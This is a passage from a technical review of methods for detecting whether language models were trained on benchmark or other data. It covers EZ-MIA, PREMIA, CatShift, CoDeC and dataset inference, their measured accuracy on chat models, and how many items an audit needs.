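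The tokens whose probability rose most were equally common in members and non-members, probably because they were terms that recur throughout the dataset. The two groups differed more on tokens that fine-tuning had made less probable, where losses rose less for members. Chen and colleagues therefore slide short windows along a text and count how many have a lower loss under the fine-tuned model, so that a few very large gains can't dominate the result. Across eleven datasets, this method had an average AUROC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best alternative.

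RLHF causes a different problem. At the optimum derived earlier, the log-ratio between the tuned model and its reference model equals r/β − log Z, so it measures how strongly the reward favors a response. A clear, polite solution that never leaked can therefore score higher than a terse one that did. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning lowered the probability of the official solutions by almost the same amount for training and held-out problems, so the log-ratio could not have distinguished the two groups.

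The auditor also has to give both models the same context. A base model has learned little about a chat template's markers, so if the context includes the template, the log-ratio also measures what the chat model learned about the format. If the developer trained the released base model on further documents before SFT, the log-ratio includes the effects of that training too.

### EZ-MIA

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) improves on the plain log-ratio by using only the tokens that the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Its test, EZ-MIA, needs token probabilities from both the fine-tuned model and the checkpoint before fine-tuning.

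The auditor scores the text with both models and keeps the positions where the fine-tuned model's top choice is not the actual token. At each of these, the auditor calculates the change in the actual token's log-probability, then divides the total of the rises, P, by the total of the falls, N:

EZ = P / N.

If the changes at five such positions are +0.6, +0.4, +0.5, −0.2 and −0.1, then P is 1.5, N is 0.3 and EZ is 5. For a text with changes of +0.5, +0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, EZ is 1. Doubling every change leaves the ratio the same, so volatile probabilities alone don't give a text a high score.

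Wrong predictions are chosen because each training update raises the actual token's score in proportion to 1 minus its current probability. A token at 0.95 gets a push of only 0.05, while one at 0.10 gets 0.90. Only members get this push directly. In one ablation, the AUROC was 0.895 using the wrongly predicted tokens and 0.797 using the correctly predicted ones. The exact formula matters less, since the share of positions with a rise did slightly better than P/N.

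Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned models for three passes over 10,000 texts and tested them on those texts and 10,000 others from the same dataset. The best earlier method, SPV-MIA, builds its reference model from text that the fine-tuned model generates. The table shows the percentage of fine-tuning texts correctly identified at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Dataset and model | Plain log-ratio | SPV-MIA | EZ-MIA | AUROC of EZ-MIA |
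|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText, GPT-2 | 5.2 | 17.5 | 66.3 | 0.984 |
| XSum, GPT-2 | 14.7 | 31.4 | 82.6 | 0.993 |
| AG News, Llama-2-7B | 3.8 | 15.8 | 46.7 | 0.961 |
| XSum, Llama-2-7B | 5.5 | 5.3 | 17.6 | 0.840 |
| WikiText, Llama-2-7B | 2.5 | 5.4 | 9.4 | 0.771 |

The gains are large but vary widely, and much of the variation comes from the training method. The researchers fully fine-tuned GPT-2 but used LoRA for Llama-2. When they fully fine-tuned Llama-2 on XSum, EZ-MIA caught 99.0% of members, up from 17.6% with LoRA. For GPT-2 on the same data, switching to LoRA cut the share from 82.6% to 1.5%. An outsider who doesn't know how a developer fine-tuned a model therefore can't predict the test's power.

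A high AUROC also didn't guarantee many detections at a strict threshold. On Enron emails with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, EZ-MIA had an AUROC of 0.886 but detected only 3.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

### From single-dataset fine-tunes to chat models

Detection is much easier in these experiments than in an audit of a chat model. The models were trained on each of 10,000 similar texts three times, with no further training afterwards. The texts all came from one source, so fine-tuning shifted comparable non-members in much the same way. SFT for a chat model may use millions of examples covering many tasks, and a benchmark item may appear only once.

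Increasing the dataset size alone makes EZ-MIA much less effective. With LoRA on Qwen2.5-1.5B, its AUROC fell from 0.870 with 10,000 training texts to 0.797 with 50,000 and 0.724 with 250,000. As a rough extrapolation, if AUROC kept falling by about 0.07 for each fivefold increase, it would be near 0.63 at two million texts, roughly the size of the SFT dataset in WildTrace. Ilić and colleagues did not test a model after a full chat-training sequence.

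The score's derivation assumes that training on a text never systematically lowers the probability of its tokens, and later training stages can also break this assumption. It is reasonable for SFT, but DPO can make even preferred responses less probable, and reinforcement learning can similarly make a text's wording less probable. In the first EZ example, lowering the last token's log-probability by another 3 nats would increase N from 0.3 to 3.3 and reduce the score from 5 to 0.45. Wang and colleagues' LiRA test, which also compares a model with a reference, lost much of its accuracy after GRPO.

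Short texts are also difficult. In Ilić and colleagues' analysis of errors on XSum articles of varying length, the non-members that EZ-MIA wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. Many benchmark questions are about as short as the wrongly flagged articles.

In the same ablation, using the much smaller DistilGPT-2 as the reference model instead of GPT-2-XL's own base checkpoint reduced the AUROC from 0.895 to 0.789. If the target has no published base checkpoint, an auditor could use a related model, but should expect a weaker test.

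### Audits of preference data

A benchmark solution may enter training as one of the two responses in a preference pair. Feng, Kasa and colleagues designed PREMIA for such data in *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024). For a single response, it divides the response's probability under the tuned model by its probability under a reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint. For a pair, it subtracts the rejected response's ratio from the preferred response's ratio.

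On pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, the AUROC for Mistral-7B was 0.935 after DPO and 0.537 after PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF. With only the preferred response, it was 0.807 after DPO and 0.535 after PPO. For single responses after DPO, results were similar when the reference was the original base model instead of the SFT model.

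This is probably because DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, whereas RLHF with PPO uses them only to train a separate reward model. The comparison may still exaggerate the difference between the methods, because the DPO runs used a learning rate about nine times that of the PPO runs. Since PREMIA performed near chance on the PPO models, a negative result is only weak evidence that a developer did not use a benchmark in PPO training.

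PREMIA did poorly on film reviews, where the preferred response was the one with positive sentiment. For Mistral-7B, the AUROC on pairs was 0.556 even after DPO. The model had learned to distinguish preferred from rejected responses with over 90% accuracy within the first fifth of a pass through the data. When a preference follows a simple rule, training affects unseen pairs about as much as training pairs. The same could happen if a developer's pairs simply contrast correct with incorrect solutions.

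Subtracting raw ratios can also miss likelihood displacement. In the earlier DPO example, the preferred response lost 4 nats and the rejected one lost 8. Their ratios are 0.018 and 0.0003, so the pair scores just under 0.018. A clean pair with ratios of 1.2 and 0.9 scores 0.3, so it looks more like training data. Subtracting the logarithms of the ratios, which gives the gap that DPO trains, would score the trained pair at 4 and the clean pair at about 0.29.

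The pair test also requires the rejected response, which a benchmark auditor will rarely have. The official solution may be public, but the developer may have paired it with the output of an unreleased model.

A stronger approach is to use reference models to learn how exposure to each text changes its score. The full version of LiRA trains many models, some with the text and some without it, and compares the target's loss on the text with theirs. *Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks* (ICLR 2026) adapts LiRA to preference data as LiRA-J. The paper compares the privacy risks of common post-training methods across several datasets and model families, and examines how regularization affects those risks.

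LiRA-J is better suited to a developer or research group that can repeat the training than to an outsider. *Exploring the limits of strong membership* (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to run ordinary LiRA on pretraining data. Preference training takes much less compute, but useful reference models would still have to resemble the target, which is difficult when nobody outside the company knows the training mixture.

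### Kernel Divergence Score

An auditor can also train the chat model further and measure how it changes. *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?* (Choi, Khanov et al., 2025) does this with the Kernel Divergence Score, which requires the model's weights and the benchmark but no labelled members or base checkpoint.

The auditor first records an embedding of each item, a list of numbers that represents the item inside the model. The similarity of two items with embeddings zᵢ and zⱼ is

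Φᵢⱼ = exp(−γ × ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²),

where γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The auditor then fine-tunes the model for one pass over the benchmark, calculates the new similarities Φ′, and computes

score = −(1/E) × Σ |Φᵢⱼ × log(Φᵢⱼ / Φ′ᵢⱼ)|.

The sum covers all pairs of items, and E is the square root of the sum of the original similarities. Choi and colleagues expect further training to change the relationships among unseen items more than among items the model has already seen, so a score closer to zero suggests more contamination. With γ = 1, a pair whose squared distance rises from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about 0.18 to the sum, while one whose squared distance rises only to 0.55 adds about 0.03.

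They tested the score on chat models, although the exposure they tested for was in pretraining. They mixed texts labelled as seen and unseen in proportions from 0% to 100% and checked whether the score rose with the seen share. The rank correlation was 0.999 for Mistral-7B-Instruct on WikiMIA, and it averaged 0.944 on six parts of the Pile, where seen and unseen texts don't differ in date. The Pile labels are reliable only if the tested model was trained on the Pile's training split and not on its validation split.

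A detector that is weak on single texts can still produce a near-perfect correlation. If seen and unseen texts differ by 0.4 standard deviations on average, the AUROC for single texts is only 0.61, but the average score over 700 texts would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the share of seen texts. Plain perplexity, also a weak detector for single texts, reached a correlation of 0.933 in the WikiMIA test. A correlation also doesn't provide a threshold for deciding whether a particular benchmark leaked.

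Choi and colleagues then ranked 11 benchmarks by apparent contamination for 13 instruction-tuned and chat models, without knowing which benchmarks had leaked. The table shows each benchmark's average rank, where 1 means most contaminated, alongside its number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.8 |
| MMLU high-school psychology | 544 | 2.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 3.5 |
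| MMLU professional psychology | 798 | 4.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 4.8 |
| MMLU professional law | 1,101 | 5.1 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 6.5 |
| PIQA | 3,084 | 8.4 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 8.9 |
| MNLI | 9,815 | 9.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 10.0 |

The ranking almost matches the order of the benchmarks by size. One pass over HellaSwag involves about 20 times as many updates as one pass over MATH-500, so it can change the model more even if neither benchmark leaked. The formula adds to this size effect because its sum grows faster than E as the number of items increases. The controlled tests avoided this by using equal-sized samples within each dataset. An auditor should do the same and include a set of known non-members to show how much change to expect without a leak.

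### CatShift

CatShift needs only generated text, access to a fine-tuning service, and a set of known non-members similar to the suspect data. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hey, That's My Data!*, describe these steps:

1. Split the suspect dataset into a training part and a test part.
2. Ask the model to complete the opening of each test item.
3. Fine-tune the model on the training part and ask for the same completions again.
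4. Measure how similar each new completion is to the old one.
5. Repeat the procedure with the known non-members and compare the two sets of similarities with a statistical test.

A p-value below 0.1 counts as evidence that the suspect data were in the original training set. Xiong and colleagues argue that models partly forget their training data and that a little retraining restores what was forgotten, so completions should change more for data the model was already trained on.

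The CatShift experiments used 600 texts for fine-tuning and 1,000 for comparison on each of the Pile's 22 parts. With Pythia-410M, CatShift flagged none of the non-member sets and missed three of the member sets. Its AUROC was 0.979, compared with 0.707 for checking how well the original model completed the texts. CatShift runs that check first and keeps its result when the p-value is below 0.001, so the 0.979 measures the two steps together.

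There is much less evidence for chat models. Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service on books from BookMIA. The p-value was 0.00006 for the presumed members and 0.71 for the non-members. But BookMIA's non-members are newer books, which a classifier can recognize from word counts. The test detects any difference in how the suspect and reference texts respond to fine-tuning, including one caused by date or style.

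CatShift and the Kernel Divergence Score also make opposite predictions about which data should change more. Both could be right, because they measure different things. If retraining raises the probability of a half-remembered word from 0.45 to 0.55, the model's output may switch to that word. The probability of an unfamiliar word could rise more, from 0.05 to 0.25, without the word ever appearing in the output.

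The direction can reverse between datasets even when the measure stays the same. Choi and colleagues also tested a score based on how much perplexity changes after fine-tuning. Its rank correlation with contamination was 0.979 on WikiMIA and −0.777 on BookMIA. An auditor therefore can't assume that fine-tuning will change perplexity more, or less, on leaked benchmark items than on clean ones.

Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, imitate further training without changing the model. They put similar examples, or altered versions of the text being tested, into the prompt and measure how much that text's log-probability improves. They expect less improvement for texts the model was fine-tuned on, because training has already produced most of the possible gain. On a medical dialogue dataset, the AUROC was 0.942, compared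 with 0.837 for Min-K%. The test is meant for models fine-tuned for a particular task and assumes that the fine-tuning data were absent from pretraining, which is often doubtful for a public benchmark.

### MIA-Tuner

*MIA-Tuner* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses further training more directly, by teaching the model itself to classify whether a text was in its pretraining data. The auditor adapts the model using texts labelled as members or non-members, then has it classify the suspect texts. The 2024 preprint reports that a small number of labelled examples is enough.

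The method raised the AUROC from about 0.7 to about 0.9 in tests on aligned and unaligned models. Those tests used WikiMIA and WikiMIA-24, where members and non-members differ in date. This is a serious problem for a method that learns from labels, because the model can learn to recognize recent events instead of its training data.

A useful control would be to give the same labelled texts to a model that had trained on neither group. If it learned to separate the groups equally well, the result would come from differences between the texts rather than from memory. Sampling members and non-members at random from the same source would also help, but, as with CalibDCD, an auditor can rarely find confirmed members.

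### Access to closed models

The tests differ in what an outsider would need to run them.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Tests on chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio and EZ-MIA | Probabilities of a chosen text from the target and its base checkpoint | EZ-MIA: only after fine-tuning on a single dataset |
| PREMIA | The same, usually with the SFT checkpoint, plus the responses | After DPO or PPO on a single dataset |
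| Kernel Divergence Score | The model's weights | Yes, for pretraining exposure |
| CatShift | Generated text, a fine-tuning service and matched non-members | GPT-3.5, on books |
| MIA-Tuner | A way to adapt the model, and labelled members and non-members | Yes, on texts that differ in date |

Many developers of open-weight models also publish the base checkpoint, but they publish the SFT checkpoint less often. For a closed model, an outsider normally has neither of these, nor the weights of the chat model itself. Lu and colleagues cite Gemini and Grok as services that return token probabilities. However, the options described earlier cover generated tokens, and the log-ratio needs the probabilities of a text that the auditor chooses.

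CatShift is therefore the most practical of these tests for a closed model, provided the company offers fine-tuning for the exact model being tested. In 2025, Xiong and colleagues listed fine-tuning services for GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM and Claude 3 Haiku, all older models. A result for one of these wouldn't apply to the company's current flagship, which may have different training data. The auditor also has to upload benchmark items to the company, which could expose a private benchmark.

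## What an audit can establish when the training mixture is unpublished

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers controlled the training data or could look it up. When the training mixture is unpublished, an auditor has no text confirmed to be in it, and so can't directly measure how often a test catches a real leak. Text known to be outside the mixture is also scarce, because almost anything public before the training cutoff could be in it. The auditor also doesn't know at which stage, if any, the developer used data related to the benchmark, so it is hard to say how familiar the benchmark should look without a leak.

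### One raised score, several training histories

Suppose a chat model has a suspiciously low loss on the test split of FarmMath. Its pretraining data may have included web pages containing the test questions. The developer may instead have used the benchmark's official training split in SFT, which can make test items more probable without a leak. Or the developer may have trained the model on thousands of similar farm problems written by another model. The table shows how each history would probably affect the probability the model assigns to three sets of questions.

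| Training history | Test split | Training split | Unpublished questions from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions in pretraining | Larger rise | Little change | Little change |
| Training split in SFT | Smaller rise | Larger rise | Smaller rise |
| Similar synthetic problems | Smaller rise | Smaller rise | Smaller rise |

An auditor who tests only the published test questions can't tell whether the model trained on them or only on related data, because one exposure to a question may raise its probability no more than related data does. Comparing them with unpublished questions from the same source would help. Related data should raise the probability of both sets by about the same amount, so a gap between them would point to a leak. If the model reproduces a long passage exactly, like the complete patch in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, that can also rule out related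 data as the only explanation.

### LLM Dataset Inference

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the date problem in WikiMIA. Min-K% separated WikiMIA's recent pages from older Wikipedia texts with an AUROC of about 0.7, although the Pythia models had trained on neither.

Their own method tests a whole dataset at once and requires a reference set that is private and comes from the same distribution as the suspect texts:

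1. Split the suspect texts and the reference texts at random into parts A and B.
2. Calculate 52 membership scores, including perplexity and Min-K%, for every text in part A.
3. Fit a linear model that uses these scores to predict which set a text came from.
4. Apply the model to part B and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like members on average.

The test repeats this with ten random splits and combines the p-values as 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₀). A combined value below 0.1 counts as detection. This threshold is strict, since ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, just under the cutoff.

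Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-12B, using 1,000 texts from each of 20 parts of the Pile. It detected the training texts in all 20 parts and produced no false positives when they compared two halves of the held-out data.

The linear model makes the method sensitive to weak signals of membership but, like other pooled tests, the method is also sensitive to small differences in difficulty or style. Maini and colleagues suggest that a writer could use unpublished drafts as the reference set. The equivalent for a benchmark is a random sample of its questions that the creators held back from publication.

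The method also needs the model's loss on chosen texts. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a version that works from generated text alone, but excludes cases where the developer trained on fewer than half of the suspect samples. Many benchmark leaks could fall below that level.

### Post-Hoc Dataset Inference

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is meant to generate the missing reference set. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) describes the procedure. The auditor cuts the suspect documents into snippets, fine-tunes a separate language model on some of them, and uses that model to write new endings for the rest. The real endings of those remaining snippets become the suspect set, and the synthetic endings become the reference set.

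Machine-written endings differ from real ones whether or not the tested model saw either, so the auditor trains two classifiers to tell them apart. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the tested model's membership scores. If the second classifier separates the endings significantly better, the auditor takes this as evidence that the model was trained on the suspect data.

The correction fails if the synthetic endings are too easy to recognize. With 2,000 documents from each of four parts of the Pile, the text-only classifier already had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90, and adding membership scores hardly changed it. Only 12 of 32 verdicts were correct. When Zarzecki and colleagues used endings from generators trained on nearly the full subsets, the text-only AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and 23 of the 32 verdicts were correct. Few benchmarks contain enough text to train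 such a generator, and GSM8K's test split was too small to run the method.

### CoDeC

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) doesn't need a reference set. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) observe that an example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps a model predict another item from that dataset, because it shows the format and vocabulary. They expect a model that has memorized the dataset to learn nothing new from the example, and think the example may even disrupt its recall.

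For each item x, the auditor calculates the average log-probability per token with and without another item from the same dataset in front:

Δ(x) = log p(x, after another item) − log p(x, alone).

The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ is negative. If a FarmMath problem goes from −1.20 to −1.05 with an example in front of it, the example helped and Δ is positive. Another that goes from −0.40 to −0.46 has a negative Δ and counts towards the score. Scores above 80% suggest contamination, scores below 60% suggest none, and scores in between are inconclusive.

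Zawalski and colleagues report a dataset-level AUROC of 99.9% for separating datasets that models had trained on from datasets published later. However, the two groups contained different kinds of text. For example, one included Wikipedia articles, and the other included benchmarks, recent books and a system log. When Zarzecki and colleagues compared the training and test splits of the same parts of the Pile, the difference almost disappeared. On the smallest Pythia model they tested, the training and test splits scored 88% and 84% for web text, and 92% and 96% for Europarl, which contains European Parliament proceedings.

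CoDeC seems to measure how familiar a kind of text is to the model more than whether the model saw particular items. In one of Zawalski and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on part of MMLU also raised the score to a high level on MMLU questions left out of training. They acknowledge that training on similar or synthetic data can produce a high score, and consider this useful because such training can also inflate benchmark results. An auditor who wants to accuse a developer of training on the test split needs to distinguish that from training on similar or synthetic data.

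Fine-tuning can distort the score in other ways. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, scored above 99% on every dataset, but these scores can't be used to tell whether it was contaminated. Its confidence fell even when the preceding text was identical to the text being scored, because the model kept predicting the end of the document and the start of a chat reply or a chain of reasoning.

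Zawalski and colleagues say that versions of the same model usually have similar scores, but their full results include large differences. On an early edition of LiveCodeBench, the score rose from 18% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 53% for the chat version. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, it fell from 33% to 0%. Fine-tuning can't remove anything from the pretraining data, so that drop must reflect a change in how the model responds to the text.

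Small benchmarks add random error. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62% on the 2025 AIME, which took place after Meta released the model. The exam has 30 problems, so the standard error of that score is about 9 points.

The results for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K are more encouraging. According to Zawalski and colleagues, Alibaba's technical report says that it trained on the official training split and excluded questions that overlapped heavily with the test split. The 1.5-billion-parameter chat model's scores were consistent with this, at 100% on the training split and 27% on the test split. But the 72-billion-parameter base model scored only 45% on the training split. If it had the same training data, the 60% threshold would have wrongly cleared it. The researchers suggest that larger models rely less on memorization. If so, a low score from a large model is weak evidence that its developer did not use the data.

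### Tests of all three methods on 25 models

Zarzecki and colleagues ran the three methods on 25 models whose training data they considered known: four Pythia models, three OLMo 2 models, seven medical models and eleven from PLLuM, a Polish family. They describe 21 of the 25 as instruction-tuned, but this count appears to include five PLLuM checkpoints they label elsewhere as base models.

Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. The table shows the results by method, and how a rule that always answers "not trained" would score, calculated from the study's own labels. CoDeC's inconclusive scores count as incorrect.

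| Method | Correct verdicts | Always answering "not trained" |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | 28 of 47 (60%) |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| All | 201 of 335 (60%) | 220 of 335 (66%) |

Overall, the methods did worse than a rule that never reports contamination. Such a rule would be useless in an audit, but the comparison shows that 60% is not a partial success.

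LLM Dataset Inference did best. By the study's labels, it detected 23 of 48 cases of training and wrongly flagged 14 of 96 cases without it. Twelve of the 23 detections came from the Pile, where the training and test splits are well matched. The method missed the Pile's web text on all four Pythia models, although Maini and colleagues had detected it on Pythia-12B. The configuration Zarzecki and colleagues describe seems to use four membership scores instead of 52, which may have weakened the test.

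The method missed most of the fine-tuning data it should have detected. It didn't detect MedQA-USMLE, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, in any of the seven medical models trained on it. It detected MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams, in four of the seven. For the PLLuM models, it detected one of 12 cases of training on supervised fine-tuning data.

The test flagged the PLLuM alignment data on every chat and instruct model, but also on all five base models, which had not gone through alignment. The test could therefore distinguish the data from the reference texts even when a model had not been trained on them. An auditor with only the chat models would have seen p-values near zero and could not have known this. When the developer has released the base model, running the same test on it is a useful check that takes little extra work.

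### Were the OLMo 2 verdicts really wrong?

Six of the 14 false positives came from OLMo 2. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP on all three OLMo 2 models, and Zarzecki and colleagues count these as errors because they consider both splits unseen. If OLMo 2 had been trained on both, all 18 of the method's OLMo 2 results would have been correct instead of 12.

The Allen Institute for AI published OLMo 2's training mixture, so outsiders can examine this label. The most likely source of benchmark questions is FLAN, a large collection of existing datasets rewritten as instructions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper that introduced the models, lists 17 billion tokens of FLAN among the sources for mid-training, which continues training on selected data after the main pretraining run.

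The paper labels this version of FLAN "decontaminated". Shi and colleagues write in their description of the OLMo-Detect benchmark that decontamination removed training, validation and test instances of evaluation benchmarks. These probably included MMLU and DROP, since OLMo 2's developers evaluated the models on both.

This supports the "unseen" label for mid-training but doesn't prove it for the whole mixture. The process may have missed reworded questions, and copies may have entered through web pages in pretraining or instruction data in post-training. MMLU's label is especially uncertain. The study may have used the large auxiliary set usually distributed as MMLU's training split, whose questions come from other benchmarks. If so, those questions could have been in the mixture under other names. They would also differ from MMLU's test questions in style and difficulty, and that difference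 alone could have triggered the test.

OLMo 2's published mixture shows that the model saw the GSM8K training split in both mid-training and post-training. The mid-training mix also contains several sets of synthetic mathematics problems written by GPT-4o and a Qwen2.5 model. The test correctly flagged the training split on all three models, but an outsider could not have determined from that result at which stage the model saw the split or how much the synthetic problems contributed.

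Zarzecki and colleagues also tested models from Google, Alibaba and Meta with undisclosed training data. They infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on GSM8K's training split, because Gemma 3 had low CoDeC scores and was the only family whose models LLM Dataset Inference did not flag for that split. This inference is weak because the largest OLMo 2 model scored only 17% on CoDeC for the same split, despite having trained on it.

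### How many items an audit needs

If a test finds nothing, the auditor needs to know its power, the probability that it would have detected contamination of a given size. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate this from two quantities. The exposed fraction α is the share of the benchmark's items that the model trained on. The detector's standardized separation is

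e = |mean score of exposed items − mean score of clean items| / standard deviation of clean items.

If a fraction α of the items leaked, the benchmark's average score shifts by α × e standard deviations. The standard error of an average over m items is 1/√m standard deviations. To detect the shift 80% of the time with a 5% false-positive rate, it has to be about 1.645 + 0.841 = 2.486 standard errors. Solving for m gives

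m ≈ (2.486 / (α × e))².

With a tenth of the items exposed and a separation of 0.5, the auditor needs about 2,470 items. Halving the separation raises this to about 9,890. The table shows the smallest exposed fraction that an audit could detect, found by rearranging the formula. The AUROCs assume normally distributed scores with equal spread.

| Benchmark size | e = 1 (AUROC 0.76) | e = 0.5 (AUROC 0.64) | e = 0.25 (AUROC 0.57) |
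|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (AIME, one year) | 45% | 91% | Not detectable |
| 500 (MATH-500) | 11% | 22% | 44% |
| 1,319 (GSM8K test) | 7% | 14% | 27% |
| 10,042 (HellaSwag) | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |

These figures assume that the auditor knows the clean average exactly. In practice, the auditor estimates it from a reference set, and a small reference set limits what the audit can detect. With 250 reference items and a separation of 0.5, the audit can't detect an exposed fraction below about 31% with the same power, however large the benchmark is.

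Fine-tuning changes an audit's power by changing e. In the earlier illustration, the random shift in each item's score lowers e from 1 to 0.71, which doubles the number of items the auditor needs. Banaei and colleagues' standardized effect fell during OLMo 2's post-training, so by the same reasoning, an audit of the finished chat model would need about two-thirds more document pairs.

Shihab and colleagues also derive a limit for any test that uses the same observations:

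power ≤ false-positive rate + ½ × √((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1).

Here ρ measures the difference in behavior between exposed and clean items, using everything the auditor observes about each item, so it is at least as large as e for any single score. If 5% of a 500-item benchmark leaked and ρ is 0.5, any test with a 5% false-positive rate has at most a 35% chance of detecting the leak. If exposure doesn't affect what the auditor observes, ρ is zero and adding items doesn't help.

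In an experiment with a small Pythia model, one kind of leak left no measurable trace. Shihab and colleagues continued the model's training with four copies of each leaked question from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The standardized gap in loss between leaked and held-out items was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with shuffled words. When only the answers leaked, the gap was −0.01, no different from the gap in a model without the leak.

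### Why the formula prescribed too few items

Shihab and colleagues tested the formula by splitting a corpus at random and training a small base model further on one half. They kept nine cases in which a text-only classifier couldn't tell the halves apart. In all nine, the formula gave too few items. Actual power was between 1% and 74% instead of the intended 80%, and the median number of items it gave was 59% of the number needed.

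A related set of trials differed greatly from a benchmark audit. Repeated training had made members so easy to recognize that the formula gave a required sample size of only 8 to 42 items. In one trial, the separation was above 4. The researchers suspect that the formula's normal approximation fails for such small samples and that their significance test was also too cautious. The approximation should work better with thousands of items, but they did not test this. They also did not test any chat models, so 2,470 is best read as a rough guide.

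Repeatedly sampling scores from known members and non-members, and running the actual test on each sample, gave better results than the formula. This method produced a recommended number of items in eight of the nine cases, with a power of 79% to 92%. In the ninth, it produced no recommendation, while the formula prescribed 22 items and achieved 1% power.

Shihab and colleagues offer a lower bound on the fraction of the benchmark that leaked. The bound makes few assumptions, but it was zero in every test with 512 items. To confirm that 10% to 20% of items had leaked, an auditor would need about 3,500 to 79,000 items in each group, depending on the detector.

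Both the power calculation and the lower bound need matched examples of exposed and clean items. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that outside auditors of closed models generally don't have these. These auditors can calculate power for an assumed separation, as in the table, but can't measure the separation for the model under test, so the error rate of a "no contamination found" result is unknown.

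### ConStat and score inflation

Leaderboard readers may care more about how much a leak raised the score than about how many items leaked. ConStat, which Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev introduced in 2024, estimates this increase by comparing a model's scores on the original benchmark and a rewritten version. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works on closed models.

Suppose a model scores 80% on FarmMath and 68% on a rewritten version, and that other models lose 4 points on average, probably because the new version is a little harder. The remaining 8 points of the drop are an estimate of how much familiarity with the original questions inflated the model's score.

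Shihab and colleagues point out that score inflation differs from the fraction of items exposed. If a model would solve 60% of the items without a leak and solves every leaked item, a leak of 20% raises its score by 8 points. If it solves only 80% of leaked items, the same rise requires a leak of 40%. If it could already solve every item, even a leak of the whole benchmark would not raise its score.

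The comparison could reveal inflation from reinforcement learning on benchmark problems, which may have little effect on the probability the model assigns to their wording. But it could miss inflation that carries over to the rewritten questions, because a model that has memorized the method for a particular problem may still apply it when the names and numbers change. The result also depends on how the other models were trained. If the same benchmark leaked into most of them, their scores will also fall on the rewritten questions, and the leak will look like a difference in difficulty between the two versions.

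### What developers can check

A developer can look for benchmark items directly in the data for each training stage, count the copies and remove them before training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a new decontamination method and its use on a mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens. Alibaba excluded GSM8K questions that overlapped with the test split, and the large gap between the CoDeC scores of the training and test splits on its smaller models suggests that this worked.

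These searches share the weaknesses of string matching, but a developer can investigate uncertain cases in ways that an outsider can't. It can read the documents that contain near matches, compare checkpoints from before and after a training stage, or train small models with and without the suspect data. It also has examples that it knows were or weren't in the training data, and can use them to measure a detector's error rates on the finished chat model.

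Screening for test items doesn't remove related data, which developers often include on purpose. The mid-training mix for Olmo 3 contains about 5 billion tokens of FLAN and more than 10 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics. An outside test could therefore flag a mathematics benchmark even if the screen removed every test item. Because Olmo 3's mixture is published, an auditor can check whether related data might explain the result.

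Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that documentation of the training data remains the most reliable basis for claims about contamination. A developer that won't release its data could still publish the matching rule it used and the number of matches it found for each benchmark and training stage. Outsiders would have to trust these counts unless an independent party could run the search.
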